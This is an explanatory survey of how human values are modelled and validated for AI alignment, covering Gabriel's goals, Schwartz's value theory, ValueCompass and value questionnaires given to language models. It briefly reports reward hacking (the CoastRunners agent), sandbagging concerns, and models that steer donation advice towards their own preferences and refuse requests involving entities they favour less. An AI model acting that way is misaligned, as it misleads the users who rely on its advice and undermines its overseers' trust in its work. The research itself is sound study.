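# How human values are modelled and validated for bidirectional human-AI alignment

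## What a model of human values is, and what the second direction of alignment adds

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in keeping with what people want or consider important. A system can do this only if it has some representation of those wants and values, such as a list of scores, a written description or a network trained on people's choices. Somebody then has to check whether the representation fits the people it describes. Most research treats alignment as one-way, with developers adjusting AI systems to people. Bidirectional alignment is the view that people also need to understand, criticise and adapt to them.

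A value is something, such as honesty or security, that a person considers important and uses to judge options across many situations. A preference is a ranking of particular options, which the person states or shows by choosing. Some researchers hold that values cannot be reduced to preferences.

### One request, six goals

Suppose a woman in London asks her AI travel assistant to book the cheapest flight to her sister's wedding in Edinburgh on Saturday. The cheapest flight lands two hours after the ceremony. Her past bookings show that she pays extra for morning flights and always uses the same airline. She doesn't know that this airline has cancelled a third of its flights this month. Her surgeon advised her not to fly after her recent ear surgery, but she understands the risk and would accept it. A few trains are running despite a drivers' strike, but she believes it is wrong to cross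 a picket line.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six goals that an AI system could align with. *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the bidirectional view, adopts this list. An AI system asked to make a booking would make a different one under each goal.

| Goal | What the assistant does | What it books |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | The cheapest ticket, which lands after the ceremony |
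| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | The cheapest flight that lands in time, late on Friday night |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | A dearer flight on Friday morning with her usual airline |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | A Friday morning flight with a more reliable airline |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for her | A seat on one of the trains |
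| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | A seat on a coach |

Gabriel works down the list because every goal on it fails in some cases. Instructions fail when the wording leaves out something important. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent rewarded in training for a high score circled endlessly for points and never finished the race. Following intentions avoids that problem, but a person can intend something foolish or harmful, and a very fast system may have to act before anyone has formed an intention. Behaviour is easy to observe, but many different sets of goals would explain the same behaviour, and everyday behaviour gives little evidence about emergencies. People also choose things that hurt them, hold preferences about how others should live, and come to want less when they have had little.

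Correcting preferences for ignorance and bad reasoning removes some of these errors, but the developer can then no longer rely on observation alone. A fully informed person may also still want what harms her, as the woman with the bad ear does. An objective account of her interests would keep her off the plane, but stealing can also be in a person's interest. Values can include moral limits, such as a rule against stealing, but then someone has to decide whose values count. Gabriel argues that, because people reasonably disagree, the central task is to find a fair process for choosing principles, not to identify the true moral theory.

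In practice, alignment work has mostly relied on preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes it as relying heavily on what users' choices or clicks suggest they want, although what people click on may not benefit them or reflect their values. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that researchers have tended to picture a single human operator, which leaves out the train drivers in the example.

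### Forms a value model can take

A value model is any representation of a person's or group's values that a machine can use to predict, choose or respond. The simplest kind is a set of questionnaire scores. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorted basic human values into ten types, including security, achievement and benevolence, some of which conflict with each other. A person's answers become ten numbers. Their order is what matters, because Schwartz holds that people act on how important a value is relative to their other values. Such scores might show that the woman puts benevolence far above pleasure, but they would not determine which ticket to pick.

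Weights in a reward function tie values more closely to decisions. A reward function gives each outcome a number, which an AI system tries to maximise. A simple one for the travel assistant might subtract 0.02 for every pound of the fare and add 2 for a morning departure. A morning flight at £120 then scores -0.4 and a night flight at £70 scores -1.4, so the assistant books the morning flight. A programmer can set the weights by hand, or an algorithm can infer weights that would explain someone's behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning.

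How an algorithm learns the weights largely determines which of Gabriel's goals they serve. As *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out, inverse reinforcement learning yields revealed preferences, while methods that try to remove cognitive biases aim for informed preferences. The paper's appendix argues that a reward function can in principle encode any desired behaviour, though it may be an awkward way to represent norms or principles that people would agree to.

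Values can also take the form of text. Participants in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had each written two to five sentences on how an AI should behave, along with a description of their own guiding principles. A language model can use such a text, and its author can read it and object to it. The study also used a form that nobody can read, a set of numbers learned for each person during training. The system places these numbers in front of the prompt to shift the model's responses towards that person's taste. A person can check whether the numbers fit only by judging the resulting responses.

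### The choice model

Between a set of worths and an actual decision stands a choice model, a formula that turns the difference in worth between two options into the probability that a person picks one of them. The usual version is the logistic one:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(-k(u(a) - u(b))))

Here P(a over b) is the probability that the person picks a when b is the alternative, u(a) and u(b) are the worth of each option to her, and exp is the exponential function. The positive number k sets how strongly her choices depend on the difference in worth. For the two flights above, u(a) - u(b) = -0.4 - (-1.4) = 1. If k is also 1, the probability that she takes the morning flight is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. If k is 3, it rises to 95%. As k approaches zero, it falls towards 50%, the same as choosing at random.

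Researchers mostly use the formula in reverse, to infer worths from choices. If the traveller took the morning flight in eight of ten comparable cases and k is 1, the difference in worth that best explains her record is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, about 1.39. Only differences in worth can be inferred, because adding ten to every worth changes no probability. Doubling every worth while halving k changes no probability either, so choices alone cannot show whether a traveller who picks morning flights more consistently than another cares more about mornings or chooses less erratically.

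Much of the training of language models uses the same curve. Preference fine-tuning trains a model further on pairs of responses where people preferred one to the other. In direct preference optimisation, the variant that Kirk and colleagues used, the worth of each response is implicit in the model's probabilities. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the model being trained assigns to the response and the probability that the starting model assigned to it. A constant called beta plays the role of k. Training adjusts the network until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made.

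All of this assumes that a single set of worths lies behind a person's choices, which can be tested. If she picks a over b 73% of the time and b over c 73% of the time, the differences in worth add up, and she should pick a over c 88% of the time. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies a related test to language models. It collects a model's estimates of what single items are worth and of how much better one offer is than another, and concludes that no single set of worths could produce all the average answers. This matters when researchers use a language model's judgments in place of a person's, because the formula would hide contradictions that the person may not share.

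### Four ways to check a value model

Validation means checking a value model against the people it describes, using their later choices, their ratings or their own endorsement. It tests whether the model is accurate, not whether the values are good, so an accurate model of a cruel person's values would pass. Gabriel argues that studying what people do or believe cannot by itself establish what they ought to do.

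Predicting held-out choices is the easiest check to automate. A researcher fits the model to, say, forty of a person's choices and has it predict ten others. With two options per choice, random guessing gets five right on average. A model of the average person is a fairer baseline, because nearly everyone shares many of the same preferences. Even a model that predicts choices accurately may not capture the person's values, because some choices, such as late-night clicks, may come from habits the person would like to be rid of.

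In a blind rating, the person whose values are modelled judges the model's output without knowing which system produced it. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 people who had rated AI responses two years earlier and let each of them talk with four language models, one of which drew on that person's old ratings. Labels such as "Model A" hid which model was which, so people couldn't favour the one based on their own ratings just because it was theirs. Such a rating measures how much someone liked a conversation just after having it, and Kirk and colleagues warn that people in short tests reward flattery.

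In an endorsement test, researchers show a person a description of their values and ask whether it represents them. This suits values described in text but hardly works for values represented as learned numbers. It comes closest to letting people decide for themselves what their values are, but a description can easily pass by accident, because almost anyone will agree with one that is vague and flattering. Careful researchers therefore mix in descriptions of other people and check whether the participant can tell the difference.

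The remaining check compares stated values with conduct. The woman says that she never crosses a picket line. If she takes the train on a strike day, her statement may have been a poor guide to her values, or she may have failed to live up to them, and researchers cannot tell which from the comparison alone. They can run the same check on a language model by prompting it to state its values and then observing what it does.

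### How good is good enough

People contradict themselves, so it is unfair to expect a model to predict their answers perfectly. A fairer standard is the self-consistency baseline, the rate at which a person's own answers agree with each other. Suppose the woman makes twenty choices between tickets, faces the same twenty a fortnight later, and answers sixteen the same way. Her baseline is 80%. A value model that predicts fifteen of the twenty scores 75%, which is mediocre compared with a perfect score but close to her baseline. Kirk and colleagues used such a baseline to test simulated users, which are language models told to play particular participants, and found that they fell far below it on individual judgements.

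The baseline is a practical upper limit, but a model can beat it. Suppose she has a settled preference on every question but slips one time in ten. Her two sets of answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), while a model that had learned her settled preferences would match either set 90% of the time. Classical test theory, the statistics behind psychological testing, has a parallel rule for ratings: the correlation between observed scores and the true scores behind them is the square root of the test's reliability. If the reliability is 0.64, a perfect predictor of the true scores would have a correlation of 0.8 with the ratings. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses this rule to set the ceiling for networks that predict how authentic people find an image. If the two rounds of questions are a fortnight apart, most disagreements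 are probably slips, but if they are two years apart, some will be changes of mind, which a model built on the old answers could not have learned.

Kendall's tau is a common measure of agreement between rankings of more than two options. It ranges from -1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one, with 0 meaning no relation. It is the number of pairs of options that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If the woman ranks her options as coach, morning flight, night flight, train, and the value model ranks them as coach, night flight, morning flight, train, the two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 - 1) / 6, or 0.67. Tau gives mistakes at the top and bottom of a list the same weight, so it would also be 0.67 if the model had instead swapped the coach and the morning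 flight, even though the assistant would then have booked the wrong ticket.

### The second direction

Even if the assistant had a perfect model of her values, the woman would benefit from knowing that it takes "cheapest" literally, checking the arrival time before she pays, and noticing if easy booking leads her to fly more than she used to. Shen and colleagues call this second direction "aligning humans to AI". They define aligning AI to humans as building what people specify into the training, steering and customising of AI systems. Aligning humans to AI means helping individuals and society to understand, criticise and collaborate with these systems and to adapt to their advance. Their definition includes learning to distrust, audit and refuse a system, so it covers more than people adapting to AI.

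The framework comes from a systematic review of papers published between January 2019 and January 2024. The search began with 34,213 records, mostly from the leading conferences on human-computer interaction, natural language processing and machine learning. A keyword filter on titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,136. The reviewers then kept the 411 papers that could help answer at least one of six questions, such as how researchers quantify human values or how people come to understand and evaluate an AI system. Two people coded each paper, and their codes matched 78% of the time, a figure that is not corrected for chance agreement.

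The review divides each direction into two questions. On the machine's side, these are which values people specify and how, and how developers build them in. On the human side, they are how people learn to perceive, explain and criticise AI, and how their behaviour and societies change in response. To sort the values, Shen and colleagues started from Schwartz's ten types and added two that people expect of a tool, usability and human-likeness. They listed 69 values under these twelve headings. For some, including loyalty and protecting the environment, they found no alignment papers in their collection.

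Shen and colleagues report gaps on both sides. Most studies collect values through explicit feedback such as ratings, and few infer them from behaviour or simulate them. Automatic evaluation is far more common than evaluation with people in the loop. Datasets of pooled preferences may favour the majority's values over those of smaller groups. On the human side, many papers study how to explain a particular AI decision, but few study how to teach the general skills a person needs to use and question such systems. Most also assume that the AI is an assistant less capable than its user. They name long-term interaction, the modelling of human values and mutual understanding as the areas most in need of work.

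The review organizes the literature, but Shen and colleagues ran no experiment to test whether people who understand a system better end up with a system that serves them better. Their counts show which topics researchers have studied most, which is weak evidence about which problems are important. The counts also reflect the review's focus on text-based language models, mainly in English, and its exclusion of physical robots and autonomous vehicles.

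*Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026), a workshop proposal, takes the idea further and describes alignment as a continuous process in which people and AI adapt to each other. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that, as AI grows more capable, a mutually beneficial relationship would last only while the AI stays sufficiently aligned with people. On that view, human adaptation cannot make up for misaligned AI. Few studies have examined mutual adaptation. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviewed 50 works and found that neither side adapts in 23 of them, only the AI adapts in 8, only the person adapts in 12, and both adapt in 7. Almost none measured whether adaptation improves what people and AI achieve together over time.

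## ValueCompass: comparing people and language models on a psychological questionnaire

In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) compared people and language models using a questionnaire based on the 56 values that Schwartz grouped into ten types. They asked people in seven countries which of these values an AI assistant should uphold, and gave the same list to five language models. The comparison is informative only if the list covers what people in different countries care about and if respondents' answers predict their behaviour. Psychologists have tested the first assumption for more than thirty years, but tests of the second on language models are recent and have had mixed results.

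### Schwartz's theory

Schwartz holds that people everywhere recognise his ten types, and that each serves a different goal. The types form a circle in the order of the table, with the last row next to the first.

| Type | Goal | Some of its values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Freedom, creativity, choosing own goals |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | An exciting life, daring |
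| Hedonism | Enjoyment | Pleasure, enjoying life |
| Achievement | Personal success | Ambitious, capable, successful |
| Power | Status and control | Authority, wealth |
| Security | Safety and stability | National security, social order |
| Conformity | Restraint towards others | Obedient, politeness |
| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | Devout, humble |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close by | Helpful, honest, loyal |
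| Universalism | The welfare of all people and nature | Equality, social justice |

Neighbouring types are compatible, because one action can often serve both. Winning a promotion, for example, brings both success and authority. Opposite types conflict. A manager who takes the credit for a colleague's work gains power at the expense of benevolence, and someone who skips a family ritual to go travelling puts stimulation above tradition. Schwartz therefore sorts the types into two pairs of opposing groups. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (achievement and power) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism falls between openness to change and self-enhancement.

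If the circle is right, people who rate power unusually high should also tend to rate achievement high and universalism low. In 1992 Schwartz published tests of the theory in 20 countries. He asked people to rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives, calculated how strongly the ratings of each pair of values correlated, and plotted the values on a map, with strongly correlated values close together. The values broadly fell into regions in the predicted order, although neighbouring types sometimes merged. In 2001 Schwartz and colleagues extended the tests with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents read descriptions of people, each a sentence or two long, and rate how much each person is like them. In 2022 Schwartz and Jan Cieciuch tested a refined version of the theory in 49 cultural groups.

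These tests concern how the values are arranged. Priorities vary widely between individuals, but national averages have much in common. Schwartz and Anat Bardi found in 2001 that benevolence, self-direction and universalism rank highest in most nations, and power ranks near the bottom. A language model could therefore resemble the average respondent simply by reproducing this common order.

### The questionnaire and its respondents

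Shen and colleagues wanted ratings tied to situations where people use AI. They chose four topics that differ in how many people a decision affects and how much is at stake: collaborative writing (one person, low stakes), education (many people, low stakes), healthcare (one person, high stakes) and public finance (many people, high stakes). They paired each topic with each of seven countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Germany, France and India), which gave 28 contexts.

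Participants read a short illustrated story about someone who uses an AI assistant. They then rated how far AI assistants should align with each of the 56 values, from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or marked the value as irrelevant. The ratings therefore measure what participants want from AI assistants, which can differ from what they value themselves. A doctor, for example, may care a great deal about enjoying life but see no place for that value in an assistant that helps with diagnoses. Many participants marked values such as wealth, devoutness and an exciting life as irrelevant, reasoning that an AI is not human.

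The 112 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each answered for one topic, which left four people in each context. The human result for "healthcare in India" is therefore the average of four people's ratings, and one unusual participant could change it noticeably.

The models were GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Llama-3-70B, Gemma-2-9B and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Shen and colleagues put each question to each model in eight wordings and averaged the answers. However, the sample prompt in the paper's appendix differs from the question that people answered. It instructs the model to suppose that it is from the United States and to rate how strongly it agrees with each value, with four possible answers that include neither "neutral" nor "irrelevant". If the other prompts followed this pattern, people rated what an assistant should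 uphold, but the models rated what a person from a given country would endorse. The models would also have been unable to mark a value as irrelevant to a task, such as national security in a writing task.

### How far the models matched

Shen and colleagues measured agreement in two ways. For the alignment rate, they reduced every average rating to "agree" or "disagree" and calculated an F1 score, which measures how well two sets overlap. They coded "disagree" as the category to detect, so the usual formula gives twice the number of values that both people and the model reject, divided by the number that people reject plus the number that the model rejects. Suppose people reject 10 of the 56 values and a model rejects 20, including 8 of those 10. The F1 score is 16/30, or 0.53, even though they agree on 42 of the 56 values. For the alignment distance, they rescaled all ratings to run from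 0 to 1 and took the difference between the human and model averages for each value, which preserves the strength of the opinions.

| Model | Average alignment rate | Germany | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama version) | 0.529 | 0.685 | 0.255 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.516 | 0.590 | 0.303 |
| o3-mini | 0.508 | 0.611 | 0.345 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.464 | 0.507 | 0.304 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.405 | 0.409 | 0.235 |

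People and models agreed that an assistant should be capable and achieve goals. They disagreed most about national security, which people often endorsed and the models largely rejected. They also differed widely on protecting a person's public image and letting people choose their own goals. The DeepSeek model rejected more values overall than people did.

All five models had their lowest score in India. The measure could be part of the reason, because a group that accepts almost everything leaves few rejections for a model to match. But the DeepSeek model's distances, which do not depend on rejections, were also larger in India than in Germany. With sixteen participants per country, these results only justify further study. The averages are hard to judge without a self-consistency baseline, such as the score one group of Germans would get against another.

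The five models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their ranking is of historical interest. The participants' written comments may stay relevant for longer. When asked what an assistant should uphold, 28 people said AI should remain subordinate to humans, and 27 mentioned fairness or avoiding bias. Schwartz's list of 56 values, which he drew up to describe people, includes neither subordination to humans nor freedom from bias.

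### Do stated values predict choices?

Shen and colleagues list as one limitation their assumption that a model can report its own values accurately. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They gave the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire to ten models released in 2024 and 2025 and to a group of Americans, then had them all choose between courses of action in everyday dilemmas.

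The dilemmas came from 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, study, relationships or ethics. Two language models wrote an action for each of Schwartz's ten value types in response to each post, and Huang and colleagues arranged these into 15,000 questions with four options each. In one post, a mother complains that her ex-partner will take their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house without consulting her. She could insist on a say in all such plans, propose a meeting to revisit what they had agreed, focus on the fun the boy will have, or remind her ex-partner of the family traditions they meant to uphold. Two experts tried to identify the action that matched a given value in 50 questions and were right 91.3% of the time.

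The human sample began with 55 people, of whom 47 passed the attention checks. Each answered about 107 scenario questions. Five of these appeared twice, with the options in a different order. People gave the same answer both times in 69.4% of cases, which is the self-consistency baseline for these choices; random choice would give 25%.

Each respondent had two profiles of ten numbers. The first contained the questionnaire scores, minus the respondent's average to correct for a tendency to rate everything highly. The second contained the share of choices for each value. The correlation between the two profiles was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. Huang and colleagues conclude that both show a gap between knowing and acting.

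The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Huang and colleagues get both figures by comparing average profiles, and a correlation across ten values is imprecise. If the values were independent data points, the 95% confidence interval around 0.41 would run from about -0.3 to 0.8. Comparing averages also cannot show whether individuals act on their values. That would require knowing whether people who score higher on tradition also pick the traditional option more often. They might do so reliably even if almost everyone prefers to propose a meeting because it is the most sensible advice.

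The same problem affects the study's other main result. In the scenarios, the profiles of any two models correlated at 0.99 or more, whether the models came from American or Chinese companies, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from -0.79 to 0.98. Huang and colleagues see this as a sign that alignment training gives models a uniform morality. But the average human profile also correlated at 0.99 with the average model profile, as one would expect if some options were better answers to the post. Each person's profile also rests on only about a hundred choices, so a value picked 10% of the time would vary by about three percentage points through chance alone. Most models answered all 15,000 questions in five wordings, which removes nearly all such noise. People surely differ more than these models do, but the correlations exaggerate the difference.

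In a further experiment, four of the models were told either to choose the action that best fitted a named value or to answer as a person who strongly holds that value. They picked the intended action 88.7% of the time under the first instruction and somewhat less often under the second. The largest drop was 6.6 points, for Gemini-2.5-Pro on achievement. Huang and colleagues call this resistance to role-play, but it could equally be good role-play, since even a very ambitious person doesn't always take the most ambitious option.

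### Preferences, advice and effort

Choosing an option in a story is very different from doing a job. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, examined what models do when nobody asks about their preferences. Concern about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, motivated the study. For instance, a model that favoured some organisations might work less hard for others. The study measured only whether preferences are associated with differences in behaviour, not sandbagging itself.

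All five models in the study showed highly consistent preferences between entities under two independent methods of asking. Slama and colleagues then had simulated users ask the models for advice on donations. The users' own priorities either matched or clashed with the model's preferences. All five models gave advice in line with their own preferences and refused requests more often when these involved entities they preferred less, without being told to act on their preferences in either case.

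The link largely disappeared when the models performed tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two models were more accurate by less than one percentage point when the task involved an entity they preferred. One model was less accurate in that case, and two showed no significant relationship. Slama and colleagues found no evidence that preferences affected performance on complex agentic tasks.

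This fits the idea that a stated preference predicts behaviour best when the behaviour resembles the original question. Recommending a charity is similar to saying which charity is better, while answering a reading question correctly is unrelated. The finding about recommendations matters more for people who rely on a model for advice, because the model's preferences are consistent enough to tilt its recommendations and they may never learn of them.

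Preferences of this kind are also easier to interpret than ratings, because a respondent can agree with all 56 of Schwartz's values but must choose one when given two options. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* uses thousands of such choices by 2026 models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, to rank well-known people, companies and countries. It measures which particular things a model favours, not which general values might explain those preferences.

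### Changing one value can move others

If values form a circle, a developer who trains a model towards security might also make it more conformist and less adventurous. Chen and Shen (2026) set out to measure such side effects in *Value Alignment Tax*. Their dataset has 29,568 combinations of a social scene, a value and an action that either supports or violates that value. A model judges the actions before and after someone tries to change one of its values. Chen and Shen convert the judgements into a score between -1 and 1 for each of the ten value types, and define the gain as the change in the target value's score.

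The simplest side effect is the average change in another value for each unit of gain. If security rises by 0.2 and stimulation falls by 0.05, stimulation has lost a quarter of what security gained. The tax itself measures something subtler, namely whether two values shift together from one scene to the next. For every pair of values u and w, Chen and Shen calculate R(u,w), the rank correlation between their shifts across all scenes. They then combine these correlations into a single figure for the whole system:

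nVAT = √(sum of all R(u,w)²) / √10

A figure near zero means the values shift independently of each other. Because the formula squares the correlations, two values that rise together add as much to the tax as two that move in opposite directions.

Chen and Shen first tried to strengthen security and weaken power, hedonism or stimulation in four models by including two, four or eight examples in the prompt. The gains varied widely, from 0.83 for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on hedonism to -0.18 for GPT-4o-mini on stimulation, where the prompt had the opposite of the intended effect. The tax varied much less, from 0.09 to 0.15, and had little relation to the gain. GPT-4o-mini had a tax of 0.15 for a gain of 0.07 on security, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had a tax of 0.13 for its gain of 0.83.

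These taxes are small, however. They can be this far below 1 only if the calculation leaves out each value's perfect correlation with itself. In that case, a tax of 0.12 means the shifts in two different values typically have a correlation of only 0.04. Some pairs are more strongly correlated, but the two values in an average pair shift almost independently.

Chen and Shen trained only one model, the small Qwen3-4B. They trained it to give less weight to power, using two methods. Direct preference optimisation produced a gain of up to 0.125, but by the last checkpoint the gain had fallen to 0.109 and the tax had reached its highest point, 0.158. The other method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Chen and Shen write that it produced the higher gain, but their results table shows a maximum of 0.029 and mostly negative figures. The evidence that training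 a model towards one value shifts others therefore comes mainly from one method applied to one model.

The values most strongly linked to the rest were often conformity, tradition and security, which are neighbours on Schwartz's circle. Chen and Shen take this as a sign that trade-offs in models follow the structure of human values. But a language model wrote the actions to illustrate Schwartz's types, so the pattern may instead come from his theory being built into the material. A stricter test would check whether strengthening a value raises its neighbours and lowers its opposites, as the theory predicts. The tax does not measure this, because squaring removes the direction of the change.

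### Models on the map of world values

The World Values Survey has a much larger human sample than any of these studies. It has covered people's morals and beliefs in more than 100 countries since 1981. *Which Humans?*, by a Harvard team, compared an AI model's answers with the survey's and found that the model's answers were closest to those of Western societies, according to MacAndrew (2026) in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*.

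*AI models' values are very different from most people's*, published by *The Economist* on 25 June 2026, compares 25 newer models with people (cited in Tunguz, *AI Worldviews*, 2026). Its questions place respondents on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival", an emphasis on economic security and safety, to "self-expression", an emphasis on personal freedom (extracts in Why Evolution Is True, *More biases of AI models*, 2026). One question is whether men have more right to a job than women when work is scarce.

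Nearly all the models were on the self-expression side. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash went beyond even Sweden, the most extreme country on that scale. On the traditional-secular scale, the GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country, and a DeepSeek model was more secular still, according to Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence*. Grok and Talkie were exceptions. Grok was more traditional than most countries. Talkie, which was trained only on text from before 1931, rated God as extremely important and was the only model outside the self-expression half. Its result suggests how much of a model's profile can come from its training text, before any developer tries to adjust its values.

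*The Economist* compared models with national averages, which hide the variation within each country. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead compared 106 models with about 95,000 individual respondents. They converted the survey answers into scores on Schwartz's ten types and put 150,000 queries to each model. The commercial models in their main comparison were an average of 0.98 from the human mean, compared with an average distance of 0.53 between people. Most of these models were closest to a group that makes up about a tenth of respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. The smaller open models varied more, and two of them were closer to the human mean than people typically are to each other.

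Zhang and colleagues also report that about half of the 21 models they examined in detail gave less varied answers than the population of any country. This is less surprising than it sounds, because one person who answered the same questions thousands of times would also vary less than a country's population. It would be fairer to compare the variety among all 106 models with the variety among people.

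These results are compatible with the correlation of 0.91 that Huang and colleagues found between the average questionnaire profiles of people and models, because correlation ignores how large the differences in scores are. If people score 1, 0 and -1 on three values and a model scores 3, 0 and -3, the two profiles correlate perfectly although the model is far more extreme. Huang and colleagues noticed this pattern in their own data, where models put values in much the same order as the average person but gave more extreme scores.

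### What a model's answers can validate

Psychologists assume that a person's answers to a questionnaire reflect something lasting about that person, and they can check this by asking again or using another questionnaire. Language models pass some of these checks and fail others. In Huang and colleagues' study, rewording the prompt changed questionnaire scores by 9.3% on average, compared with 2.5% for choices in scenarios. Zhang and colleagues found that describing a situation of social pressure or hierarchy shifted most of the ten scores. Having the model reason before answering also shifted scores slightly, mainly towards hedonism and achievement.

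Studies disagree on how much the language of a questionnaire affects a model's answers. Huang and colleagues gave ten models the questionnaire in English and Chinese, and each model's two profiles correlated at 0.95 or higher. *AI Bias* gave four models 260 items from the World Values Survey in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and found that the answers depended more on the language than on the model. These findings can both be true, because the order of ten broad averages may stay stable while answers to particular questions, especially political ones, change a great deal.

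Different questionnaires should also agree if they measure the same thing. Zhang and colleagues list stimulation as the leading value of GPT-4o and most other commercial models. Huang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4o, and found that most showed little preference for stimulation. One study derived its scores from a survey not designed to measure Schwartz's types, and the other used Schwartz's own instrument. Until someone explains the difference in results, a statement such as "this model values stimulation" needs to name the questionnaire.

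A model may also have learned about the test in training. Schwartz's questionnaires and decades of published results are available online, and at least two of the prompts that Huang and colleagues used mention him by name. A model trained on this literature could give the typical human ranking because it is the expected answer. People may also give the answer they think is expected, but few of them know how the questionnaire is scored.

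Within these limits, questionnaires are useful for comparisons in which everything but the model stays the same, such as whether a new release endorses different values from the last one. They can also show whether a model's answers differ between languages. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* proposes making such comparisons continuously, using standard questions from the World Values Survey in several wordings. Developers who have stated which values a model should endorse can also use a questionnaire to check whether it endorses them when asked. These results do not establish how the model will act. To learn that, researchers have to observe its behaviour in tasks or, as Anthropic has done with Claude, in real conversations.

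People's responses in ValueCompass are more valid than the models' because people are the right authority on what they want from an assistant. Their ratings could serve as a standard for judging a model's conduct if each came from many more than four people. Even then, they would be averages for a country and a topic, and would not show what an individual user cares about.

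## The moral graph: collecting values by interview

Two people who give honesty the same score on a questionnaire may mean different things by it. One may mean admitting when the evidence for a claim is weak, and the other may mean speaking from the heart even when that is risky. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) proposed having a language model interview people about what they pay attention to when they choose, and then asking other people which of the resulting values are wiser. The output is a moral graph, a network of short value descriptions that a developer could use to train a model. In a trial with 500 Americans, most participants endorsed the process and the description of their own value. Nobody has yet shown that they would endorse a model trained on the graph.

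### Values as what people attend to

Much alignment research aims to build systems that do what their operator intends. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because competition can lead to harm even when the operator intends none. For example, a model that helps a political party win votes may, under pressure from rival parties, produce campaigns so persuasive that they damage public debate.

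They consider slogans and broad principles too vague to replace the operator's intent. Their main example is Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which members of the public proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. The statements that won support included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people can vote for either statement with different things in mind, and neither statement helps a model answer a hard question. Preferences and rules are more specific, but they leave out the reasons behind them. Someone who wants a chatbot to send a pregnant girl to her religious leader may think she needs advice from a person with more life experience, and an aunt might do as well.

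Klingefjord and colleagues therefore borrow the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. A person picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants one that is open and allows an intimate conversation. Intimacy counts as a value because the person cherishes it in friendship, while being open is merely instrumental because it only makes the dinner possible.

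Klingefjord and colleagues define an attentional policy as something a person attends to when choosing. A policy is constitutive if the person regards attending to it as part of living well. A value is a set of constitutive policies that people often use together in one kind of situation. A values card records the set as a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for instance, lists what ChatGPT should look for: signs of genuine curiosity, chances to guide users towards their passions, and moments when their eyes light up. The researchers acknowledge that the best values for a person in some role may not suit a machine in the same role, and this card is an example because a text chatbot cannot see anyone's eyes.

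They also set out six criteria for an alignment target, meaning a body of data that developers can turn into a training objective.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fine-grained | Clear guidance for particular situations |
| Generalizable | Values that carry over to new situations |
| Scalable | Wiser values as more people take part |
| Robust | Resistance to manipulation by outsiders |
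| Legitimate | Endorsement by the people whom the model affects |
| Auditable | A record that people can inspect and trace back to its sources |

They argue that every established method fails at least one of these criteria. When paid raters compare responses, their ratings leave no readable record of the values behind them. People can read a list of principles but cannot tell which one should apply to a given response. Voting includes everyone but favours the popular view over that of people who know the situation first-hand.

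### The argument over preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a broader philosophical case against a cluster of views they call preferentism. On these views, people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, rational agents maximise expected utility, and an aligned AI satisfies the preferences of its user or, if it serves many people, their combined preferences.

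One objection is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a preference shows what they concluded but not why. The London traveller who won't cross a picket line books a coach rather than a train on a strike day. A model that learned only that she ranks coaches above trains would keep booking coaches after the strike ended.

Some values may also be impossible to measure on one scale. Suppose a man cannot decide between working as a nurse and as a music teacher. If he valued the two jobs equally, an extra £100 a year for nursing would settle the matter, but it probably wouldn't. A utility function cannot represent this, because it gives each job a number and so must rank one above the other or treat them as equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representations that leave some pairs of options unranked.

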